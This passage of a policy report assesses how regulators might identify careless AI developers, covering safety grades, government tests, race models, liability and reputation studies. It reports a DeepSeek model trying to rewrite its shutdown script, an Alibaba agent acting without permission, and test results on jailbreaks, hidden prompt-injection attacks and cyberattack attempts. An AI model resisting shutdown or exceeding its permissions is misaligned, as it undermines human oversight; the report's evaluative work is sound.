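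Grades can go out of date too. DeepSeek got an F partly because it had no published framework. On December 3, 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Under the policy, approval to offer a model online no longer means approval to release its weights. That would be a real safeguard if DeepSeek applies it, but nobody outside the company has had time to find out whether it does.

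### Testing the models

A test of a released model depends less on what its developer chooses to publish. In July 2026 the American testing centre CAISI examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a mixed picture:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious requests about hacking | Refused most, even when testers used jailbreaks, wordings designed to get round a refusal |
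| 10 tasks that involved building a working software exploit | Refused none |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| Attempts to hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails, calendars and documents | Resisted all publicly known attacks; held out longer against custom-made ones than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

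Which company looks least careful therefore depends on the test. For biology, Z.ai had weaker safeguards than the American companies but stronger ones than its Chinese competitors. For hacking, the result depended on whether the request sounded malicious. The model's safeguards would hardly hinder a criminal who presents the work as a routine technical task.

The comparison with American models was not quite like for like, because CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers but used the American models through online services that can include extra filters. This is a fair way to compare a criminal's options, but a less fair way to judge Z.ai's care, because the company may have filters on its own service. Such filters can make a large difference. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried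 to rewrite the script for shutting it down 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

CAISI also tried to defeat the safeguards only by rewording its requests. It did not remove them, which users of an open-weight model can do. A determined user could therefore get at least as much out of GLM-5.2 as CAISI did, and probably more.

How much a model's failure to refuse matters also depends on what the model can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, though it was not especially good at them. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.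 The best American models reached step 28.5 on average with their extra filters switched off, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, reached step 11. Neither Chinese model's safeguards prevented this kind of work, so Kimi K3 was more worrying than GLM-5.2 because it was more capable.

Developers' own test reports need checking. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. But on a programming test that CAISI had kept private so that developers couldn't train for it, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026*, warns that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm the results developers report.

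Tests can also come too late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use. Such tests may be early enough to protect customers, but they can't prevent an accident during that period.

### Security, which outsiders can hardly judge

Public evidence is weakest on security. The institute couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights because companies rarely disclose it. They have a good reason, since a detailed description of their defences would also help a thief. The institute instead looked at how companies assess their models' hacking abilities, but a company could do that very well and still have poor security itself.

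Developers' safety frameworks contain a few clues about their security. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI the best mark for letting outsiders check its security, but it was only 50%, and it was for a commitment rather than the results of any check. The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence of good security, because a company may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about one. Nobody can therefore tell from public sources which frontier developer has the weakest security, even though the risk of a leading model being stolen depends on that developer. To find out, a regulator would need the power to order an inspection and read the results in confidence.

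### Why the most open company can look the worst

The most obvious way to find a careless company is to count what goes wrong. Stanford HAI counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. But somebody has to notice an incident and report it before anyone can count it. The number of known incidents is therefore a product of three things:

Reported incidents = use × incidents per use × share that become public

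If people used AI 55% more in 2025, the count of reported incidents would have risen by 55% even if AI had become no more dangerous to use. If they used it twice as much and reported the same share of incidents, a 55% rise in the count means that incidents per use fell by 22%. The count would also rise if journalists took more interest in incidents or companies became more open about them.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Suppose that, of the two imaginary companies in the discussion of everyday harms, the large, careful one investigates complaints and publishes what it finds, so that 20% of its harms become public. The small, careless one investigates nothing, and only 2% of its harms become public.

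| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 10 million |
| Actual harms | 500 | 200 |
| Reported harms | 100 | 4 |
| Actual harms per million users | 1 | 20 |
| Reported harms per million users | 0.2 | 0.4 |

By raw count, the careful company looks 25 times worse. Dividing by the number of users ranks the companies correctly, but the careless one still looks only twice as dangerous as the careful one, when it is really 20 times as dangerous. If the careful company became a little more open and half of its harms became public, it would look worse than the careless one even per user. A regulator who punished companies based on such figures would encourage them to stop looking for problems.

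It isn't always clear which company an incident should count against, either. The experts who graded Google DeepMind for the Index considered lawsuits over deaths and self-harm that plaintiffs link to Character.AI, a chatbot from a separate company. Counting those cases only against the company that ran the chatbot would change the ranking.

Incident records are more useful for judging how a company behaves after something goes wrong. A regulator can ask whether the company found the problem itself, how long it took to tell anyone, and whether it happened again. The Index partly works this way. For example, when an Alibaba AI agent acted without permission, reviewers gave the company credit for handling it properly.

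### Whether the company at the back is the danger

Some evidence supports the common assumption that lagging developers are careless. The three companies with the best grades in the Index (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) also make the most capable closed models. That may be partly because rich companies can afford more safety staff and longer documents.

There are also clear exceptions. Stelling and colleagues counted xAI and Meta among the five most advanced developers, but xAI failed in the Index and Meta got a D+. On governance, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored below the median of the 12 companies, while G42, which is not one of the five, scored well above it. Several of the incidents disclosed in 2026 happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies with the highest scores. Those disclosures may partly reflect openness, but they show that serious failures don't happen only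 at the lowest-scoring developers.

A small developer can also be careless and nearly harmless. In the following example of three imaginary companies, carelessness and capability are scores out of 10, and reach is the number of users in millions.

| Company | Carelessness | Capability | Reach | Carelessness × capability | Carelessness × capability × reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 10 | 500 | 20 | 10,000 |
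| Q | 5 | 8 | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| R | 9 | 2 | 5 | 18 | 90 |

Judged on precautions alone, R is the least careful of the three companies, and it would come last in most published rankings. If capability also counts, Q is the worst, because it has a powerful model and mediocre precautions. If reach counts as well, P is the worst, even though it is the most careful of the three.

Which column to use depends on the type of risk. Everyday harms grow with reach, so for these a regulator should use the last column and start with P. A catastrophic accident could happen before the model has any customers, so the column without reach is better and Q is the first concern. For deliberate misuse, the regulator should look for the least careful company whose model is capable enough, which is again Q if the crime needs a capability above 2 and up to 8.

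The multiplication is crude because it assumes that a carelessness score of 10 is exactly twice as bad as a 5, and nobody has shown that letter grades or framework scores work like that. The order of P, Q and R is more informative than the size of the gaps between them, and a regulator should check whether that order stays the same after small changes in the scores. If reach is left out, for instance, P and R are so close that a capability score of 3 for R would put it ahead of P.

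Reach can be even harder to measure. Suppose R releases the weights of a new model with a capability of 7, and other companies build it into their products. If the score leaves out reach, R's rises to 63, the highest of the three. If the score includes reach, R's rank depends on how many people use the model. With 50 million users, R scores 3,150 and is still in last place, but with 200 million it scores 12,600 and is in first. R itself may not know how many users there are, because it can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

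American lawmakers have run into this problem with Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that businesses across the American economy already use them, but that much of this use is hard to track. A regulator could get a better estimate by asking the businesses that build on these models, since they know which ones they use and how many customers they have.

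## Judging how competitive and financial pressure reduces care

A developer may take too little care because a rival is close behind, because it is short of money, or because its managers underestimate the danger. A regulator needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Making a company hold more cash won't help if it is mainly afraid of losing its lead, and a rule that binds one company won't stop its competitors from racing.

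Most research on these pressures uses simplified models in which each company weighs what it would gain and lose by taking more care. The models show how pressure could make a sensible company careless, but not how often it does. There is much less evidence from real companies.

### How a close rival limits the leader's care

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

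Score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The chance that this AI works as intended equals the team's safety level, and if it doesn't, it causes a disaster for everyone. A safety level of 0.7 therefore means a 30% chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity can represent how much they would lose by coming second.

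Suppose that a leader and one rival know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level s. The rival reasons as follows:

1. To win, it must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The best it can do is just under s − Δ, and since that is also its chance of success, that is what winning would be worth.
2. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s.
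3. It therefore accepts second place only if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that s can be no higher than Δ/e.

If the leader took more care than Δ/e, the rival would cut its own precautions by enough to overtake. The leader therefore chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With an enmity of 0.5, the results are:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
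|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

The rival loses all of these races, but the closer it is, the more dangerous the leader's AI becomes. In this model, anything that slows the rival also makes the leader more careful. Some real companies' safety policies similarly let them lower their safeguards after a rival does.

The result depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability could be anything from 0 to a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With n teams, the safety levels are:

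| What each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader |

The first formula comes from weighing the expected gain from a small cut in safety, ε, against the expected loss. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es, so the expected gain is esε/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens when its safety level, s, is µ/(en).

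The formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, and adding teams makes it more dangerous. It is less clear whether teams should learn about their rivals. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a very capable leader takes risks if the second team is close. Making capability public is more dangerous when enmity and µ are high, but it can be safer when they are low, as the third row shows.

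These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to convert a three-month lead over the best open-weight developer into a value of Δ, and the race between real AI companies may have no single finishing line.

### When leaders and laggards behave differently

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They write about two states developing a dangerous military technology, but the same reasoning can apply to companies. A number they call decisiveness, m, controls how much a better score helps:

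Chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The higher m is, the more the outcome depends on who is ahead and the less it depends on luck. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% of the time if m is 20. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, so both sides take more care. In one example, publishing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m is above about 6.

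As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, as before, and the laggard's approaches (1 − e) times that. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. The laggard is the less careful of the two, but the leader is also far less careful than it would be with a larger lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser tests its own version of the technology, so that its precautions matter too. This is closer to the AI industry, where companies in second and third place also release models. They find that the danger rises because each side controls only part of the overall safety, so it benefits less from its own care and takes less of it.

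A closer race can be less dangerous in some models. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, lets competitors delay using a technology until they know how to make it safer. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard gambles on the technology to get ahead, and the danger falls if it catches up. A regulator therefore can't judge the pressure on a company from the size of the gap alone.

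This also makes it hard to know which developers to subsidise. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer that was much more careful than its rivals often made the outcome safer, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more careful could make it less safe.

### Whether fear of a shared disaster holds companies back

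A selfish company has less reason to avoid causing a disaster if it would also suffer from one caused by a rival. Suppose a company believes that a competitor is about to release a system with a 10% chance of disaster. If it releases an equally risky system first, it faces the same 10% chance but might gain the rewards of being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the decision, and companies race as if the risk did not exist.

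*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. As the number of firms grows, each devotes more of its resources to speed and less to safety. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they would expect success to leave them worse off. In a smaller market, giving every firm more resources can reduce the danger, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. The researchers told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that these results could explain why executives who warn about AI and call for regulation keep building it.

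In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

Suppose that two firms' profits would each grow by 20% a year if both developed at full speed, but by only 10% if both kept pace with safety research. If outrunning safety research creates a constant risk of disaster, the firms do better by racing together than by holding back together as long as that risk is below about 10% a year. This threshold is alarming for everyone else because it reflects only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also bore the losses to society.

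When the risk is low enough, racing is the only stable outcome. At moderate risk the firms may either race or show restraint, and at high risk only restraint is stable. Under restraint, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader moves some distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. So a lagging developer working at full speed doesn't prove that cooperation has failed.

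The two views differ over whether one company can lower the danger by stopping. In the two-firm model it can, because the danger depends on the leader, and the follower needs time to catch up. If half a dozen companies are about to release similar systems, a pause by one of them lowers the danger much less, and the argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* becomes more convincing.

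The models also lead to conflicting conclusions about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more can make teams more reckless. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a cheat can build a large lead before its rival responds. Teams in the older model make a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other for years. The newer model fits AI developers better in this respect, and it supports disclosing unreleased capabilities to regulators and rivals.

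*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can slow companies down, because a firm may delay a product to learn from a rival's experience. Firms are more likely to rush a release when being first brings a large advantage and when their technology is similar.

### Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause

A company with too little money to lose can also be careless, even without a rival. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that lawyers call judgment-proof because they cannot pay in full what they owe for harming others.

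Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and $50 million of extra testing would cut the chance to 0.2%. The developer must pay for any harm but can't pay more than it owns.

| | Company that can pay in full | Company with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after an accident | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected payment without testing | $100 million | $10 million |
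| Expected payment with testing | $20 million | $2 million |
| Saving from testing | $80 million | $8 million |
| Saving minus the $50 million cost | $30 million gain | $42 million loss |

The testing is worthwhile for society because it costs $50 million and prevents $80 million of expected harm. But if the company cares only about damages, it won't pay for the testing unless it owns at least $6.25 billion.

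Even a rich company can have this problem, because some possible harms from AI are larger than any developer could pay for. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer with $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The last two columns add each programme's cost to the damages the company expects to pay and to the harm society expects to suffer, respectively.

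| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer will choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for society. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, which works like the due-care standard described earlier, and argues that it would encourage both of the more expensive programmes.

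His figures support only part of that claim. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because it would pay $50 million and no damages instead of a total of $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still choose the basic one and risk losing everything, because the threat of damages can't make a company spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

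The case for negligence also depends on whether care requires effort or money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that a judgment-proof party takes more care under negligence than under strict liability if care requires effort, but less if it costs money. Testing AI models requires both, so neither rule is clearly better.

Governments could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can shut out companies with few assets even when their work is worthwhile. He also finds that compulsory insurance improves care mainly when insurers can observe how careful a company is, which would be difficult for any insurance pool that AI developers set up.

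### What happened at airlines

The effects of financial pressure are easier to study in airlines than in AI companies, because airlines have decades of accident records. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Those with lower profits had higher rates of accidents and of less serious incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines. This is consistent with a shortage of money reducing care, but poor management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

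However, a later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Among the 133 American airlines he examined from 1990 to 2007, each 10% difference from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Airlines close to their target may have been the most dangerous because a small saving could decide whether they met it. Madsen didn't think that managers consciously cut safety spending for this reason.

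The effect was also small. Madsen told The Daily Universe (*BYU study finds link between airline profitability and risk*, 2012) that a person could fly every day for about 35,000 years before dying in a crash, or for more than 32,000 years if the risk were 7% higher.

The studies give regulators some reason to watch companies in financial trouble, but not to assume that the poorest company is the least careful. A company about to miss a sales target or a launch date may deserve just as much attention. Such pressure could reduce care more in AI than in aviation. A crash kills an airline's own customers and crew and brings in official investigators, whereas an AI developer may never hear about the harm its model does to strangers.

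### What happened at AI companies

The most specific claims about an AI company shortening its safety tests concern OpenAI, which was a leader at the time. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing the company over its chatbot's alleged role in his death. According to Ramakrishnan, the estate alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day. The estate also alleges that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Other plaintiffs have made similar allegations, and one also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

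These are allegations, not court findings, and Ramakrishnan reports that developers facing such lawsuits have replied that they took reasonable precautions. If the allegations are true, they fit the race models well, because the pressure came from a close competitor and affected the leading company.

Other evidence is weaker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites safety researchers who resigned from leading developers in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, because they believed commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. Their resignations show that insiders were worried, but not how much testing the companies skipped. xAI may have released Grok 4 without a model card because it was in a hurry, or because it cared less about publishing one.

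A regulator with the power to demand documents could better judge whether pressure reduced care by comparing a company's original testing schedule with the tests it completed before launch, and checking whether a rival had announced anything between the schedule and the launch.

Experiments can isolate the effect of competition, though only with small stakes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance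 of being the last.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that personal attitudes to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. When they looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high.

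The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weak, despite the paper's title. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The finding about copying an opponent is more solid, but the researchers had not planned to test either effect. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the game can't show how people treat risks to outsiders.

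### When safety pays

Competition does not always drive down safety. Drug companies gain a great deal by being first, and if competition always had that effect, medicines would be much more dangerous than they are. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, compare the AI and drug industries in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They point out that companies normally have three financial reasons to make safe products: customers prefer them, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators punish violations. They think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom mainly because these pressures are already strong in their industry.

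Some of the same pressures exist in AI. A bank that buys a chatbot for its customers has good reason to test it and to drop a supplier whose product gives out account details. Lawsuits can hurt a developer's reputation as well as its finances, and Ramakrishnan cites research in which companies feared the bad publicity more than the damages. This matters for judgment-proof companies, which can still lose customers even when they can't pay victims. Being first may also be worth less than the race models assume, because a later company can learn from the first one's research and mistakes, as Askell and colleagues note. Many people who work at AI companies also care about safety for its own sake.

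Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Few buyers can judge a complex AI model, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor method if the first failure could be a catastrophe. The developer may not know the danger either. An overconfident company will skip a test it considers pointless, even if it has plenty of money and no close rivals.

Customers also have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. Those people can't put pressure on a developer by cancelling a subscription, and they can hardly sue if they don't know which model a criminal used. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to fix everyday faults that customers notice, and the weakest incentive to prevent misuse and disasters too large for any company to pay for.

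Very fast progress would weaken them further. Askell and colleagues argue that if one new system put its developer years ahead, the developer could gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts had time to react.

Liability can even discourage safety work. Ramakrishnan warns that a company may avoid investigating a danger because the results could help someone sue it. He concludes that governments or neutral experts need to check developers' precautions before harm occurs. To do that well, regulators would have to understand the technology in detail. They would also have to oversee developers abroad, because a private AI company can generally move to another country fairly easily, as Askell and colleagues point out.

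## Measuring how one company's failure hurts its rivals

A careless company can cost its competitors money if customers, investors or officials conclude that the others are no better. The economist Jean Tirole showed that this conclusion can be sensible for someone who knows little about any of the companies, though it may be unfair to the careful ones.

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) assumes that outsiders know something, but not everything, about how each member of a group has behaved, so they judge each member partly by what they know about the rest. If outsiders knew everything, they would judge each member separately and the group's reputation wouldn't matter, while members would have no reason to protect that reputation if outsiders knew nothing.

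In his model, a buyer can give a supplier either an important job, which a dishonest supplier could ruin, or a minor one, where dishonesty does less damage. The buyer sometimes hears about a supplier's past cheating, but not always. In a simplified version, let q be the share of suppliers who are honest and x the chance that the buyer hears about a cheat's record. For a supplier about whom the buyer has heard nothing bad:

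Chance that the supplier is honest = q/(q + (1 − q)(1 − x))

| Share of honest suppliers (q) | Chance of hearing about a cheat (x) | Chance that a supplier with a clean record is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 89% |
| 30% | 50% | 46% |
| 30% | 90% | 81% |

Suppose the buyer offers the important job only if this chance is above 50%. An honest supplier would get the job in the first case and lose it in the second, although it behaves the same way in both. It would get the job back in the third case because the buyer is better informed, even if the other suppliers are no more honest than before.

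The damage can also last. In one of Tirole's examples, a brief increase in corruption leaves many people with bad records and little reason to become honest. Newcomers then face so much suspicion that they gain too little from being honest, so they cheat too. A short crackdown doesn't restore trust. Tirole was writing about people within a company or a country, but a careful new AI developer could have the same problem if it entered a market after others had ruined buyers' trust.

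### Why outsiders judge companies together

In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett applied similar reasoning to whole industries, using the term "reputation commons" for a reputation that companies share because outsiders can't tell them apart. The name comes from common land, where each farmer gains from grazing one more cow but everyone suffers if the grass runs out. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gives the example of contaminated spinach, which reduced sales of all salad products, including those from companies whose products weren't contaminated.

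Officials and campaigners may treat companies alike for other reasons. The American government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it couldn't work out which of them had filled the dumps. Regulators often set one rule for an industry because it is easier to administer. Protesters against poor working conditions targeted Starbucks and Nike, although Barnett and King say conditions at those companies' suppliers were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers.

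A shared reputation matters more in some industries than in others. King, Lenox and Barnett argued that outsiders who are numerous, scattered and different from each other put less pressure on an industry, because they find it hard to act together. A few large companies can resist a boycott more easily than many small ones, and customers are less likely to boycott a supplier they never deal with directly. This suggests that a consumer boycott would have little effect on frontier AI developers, since there are few of them and many people use their models through other companies' products. But regulators don't have the same difficulty acting together.

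### How much of the damage a careless company pays for

When an accident harms the whole industry's reputation, the company that caused it bears only part of the loss. *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) models how this affects a company's decision to take precautions.

In a simple example, five identical companies each have a 10% chance of an accident in a given year, and each could remove its risk with a precaution that costs $20 million. A company that has an accident pays $100 million in damages. Every company, including those that did nothing wrong, also loses $85 million of business if the industry has one accident, or $270 million if it has two. The second accident does more harm than the first because people are then more likely to see a pattern.

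The following table shows what a company expects to save by taking the precaution, in millions of dollars:

| Other companies that skip the precaution | Damages saved | Own lost business saved | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.5 | 22.5 |

The precaution is worth $20 million to a company only if at least two of the others skip it, so the industry ends up with three companies that take it and two that don't. Those two skip it because they do better by relying on the others' care, not because they are poorer or less competent.

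For the industry as a whole, the precaution is worth taking in every row. Even in the first row, it saves $52.5 million, made up of $10 million in damages and $42.5 million in lost business ($8.5 million at each of the five companies). If the effect on reputation were much weaker, none of the companies would take the precaution, and if it were much stronger, all of them would.

Some economists think a shared reputation can make companies more careful. In *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, Neeman, Oery and Yu point out that a company with an excellent individual reputation may be tempted to put in less effort for a while. A shared reputation is never quite as good, so the temptation is weaker. Fleckinger (2024) finds that the more efficient producers in a group may work harder because the others don't, which can raise overall quality, but such groups tend to break up unless the members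 who benefit compensate those who do the work. A careful AI developer that pays for its own safety work and gets no compensation from its rivals would have good reason to want customers to judge it separately.

### When rivals gain

A failure can also help competitors, because some dissatisfied customers switch to them. Suppose 40 million people use company A's chatbot and 60 million use company B's. After a scandal at A, 10 million of its users leave. Eight million of them switch to B, and the rest give up chatbots.

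If 3 million of B's own users also give up chatbots, B still ends up with 65 million, 5 million more than before. If 10 million do, it ends up with 58 million. In the first case, B's managers might wrongly think the scandal had not hurt their reputation, because total sales show only the difference between the customers B won and the ones it lost.

Some studies have found that rivals gain overall. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* examines 1,460 recalls announced by American agencies between 1990 and 2014 and finds that competitors' shares rose briefly around the announcements. In *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, Stern finds that American medical device makers' own recalls slowed their work on new products, while competitors' recalls sped it up, presumably because the companies saw a chance to win customers.

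### How an event study works

Most research on harm to rivals uses share prices, through a method called an event study. The idea is to estimate how a company's shares would have moved if the accident had not happened, and compare that with what they did. For an accident at a rival, the steps are:

1. Use share prices from before the accident to find out how closely the company's shares normally follow the stock market.
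2. Use that relationship to predict the shares' return on each day after the accident, given what the market did.
3. Subtract the predicted return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over several days.
5. Repeat this for many companies and accidents, and take the average.

The prediction in the second step is usually a straight line:

Predicted return = a + b × market return

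For example, a company's shares might normally move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%, so a is 0 and b is 1.2. If the market falls by 0.5% on the day after a rival's accident, the shares should fall by 0.6%. If they actually fall by 1%, the abnormal return is −0.4%.

The method works best for events that nobody expected, such as an explosion. Investors may hear rumours of a recall before it happens, so *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, estimated how the shares normally behaved using only prices from more than ten trading days before each recall.

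A fall in the share price shows that investors expect lower profits, but not why. They may expect customers to leave, insurers to charge more or the government to impose new rules. The method also works only for publicly traded companies whose profits depend substantially on the industry being studied. Google DeepMind is a small part of Alphabet, which earns most of its money in other ways, so even a serious loss of trust in DeepMind's AI models might hardly affect Alphabet's share price.

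### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

Barnett and King's study of the American chemical industry is the most useful one for judging harm to rivals, because it covers the periods before and after a disaster. On December 3, 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Five years later the industry's American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a safety programme that its members had to join.

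Barnett and King identified 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions, leaks and spills, and found 359 possible accidents. They could establish when and where 123 of these happened, how severe they were and which company was responsible. They kept 92 of those 123 after removing 15 that hurt nobody, 15 that coincided with other important news about the company, and Bhopal, which was too extreme to compare with the rest.

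An average accident, which injured three or four employees, reduced the responsible company's share price by about 1.4% over five days. If an employee died, the price fell by a further 2.6%. The effect on other companies depended on the period:

| Period | Average loss of share value at other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| 1980 to 1984, before Bhopal | 0.3% |
| 1985 to 1989, after Bhopal | 1.1% |
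| 1990 to 2000, under Responsible Care | Almost none |

For a company worth $10 billion, these losses come to $30 million per accident before Bhopal and $110 million after it. They are small for one company but can add up across an industry. If ten companies of that size each lost 1.1%, they would lose $1.1 billion in total, while a company of the same size that had the accident would lose $140 million at the average rate of 1.4%.

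Investors did distinguish somewhat between chemical companies. Those with a plant in the same narrow line of business as the one where the accident happened did worse than other chemical companies, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points depending on the version of the analysis. An AI developer might likewise suffer more from a failure at a company that sells the same kind of product.

#### What Responsible Care changed

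Barnett and King found no sign that the programme protected its members from other companies' accidents. When an accident happened elsewhere, members' shares fell about as much as those of non-members. But accidents at members' plants did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. Before the programme, other companies' shares fell about 0.8 percentage points more after an accident at a company in the trade association than after one at a company outside it. Under the programme, this difference disappeared.

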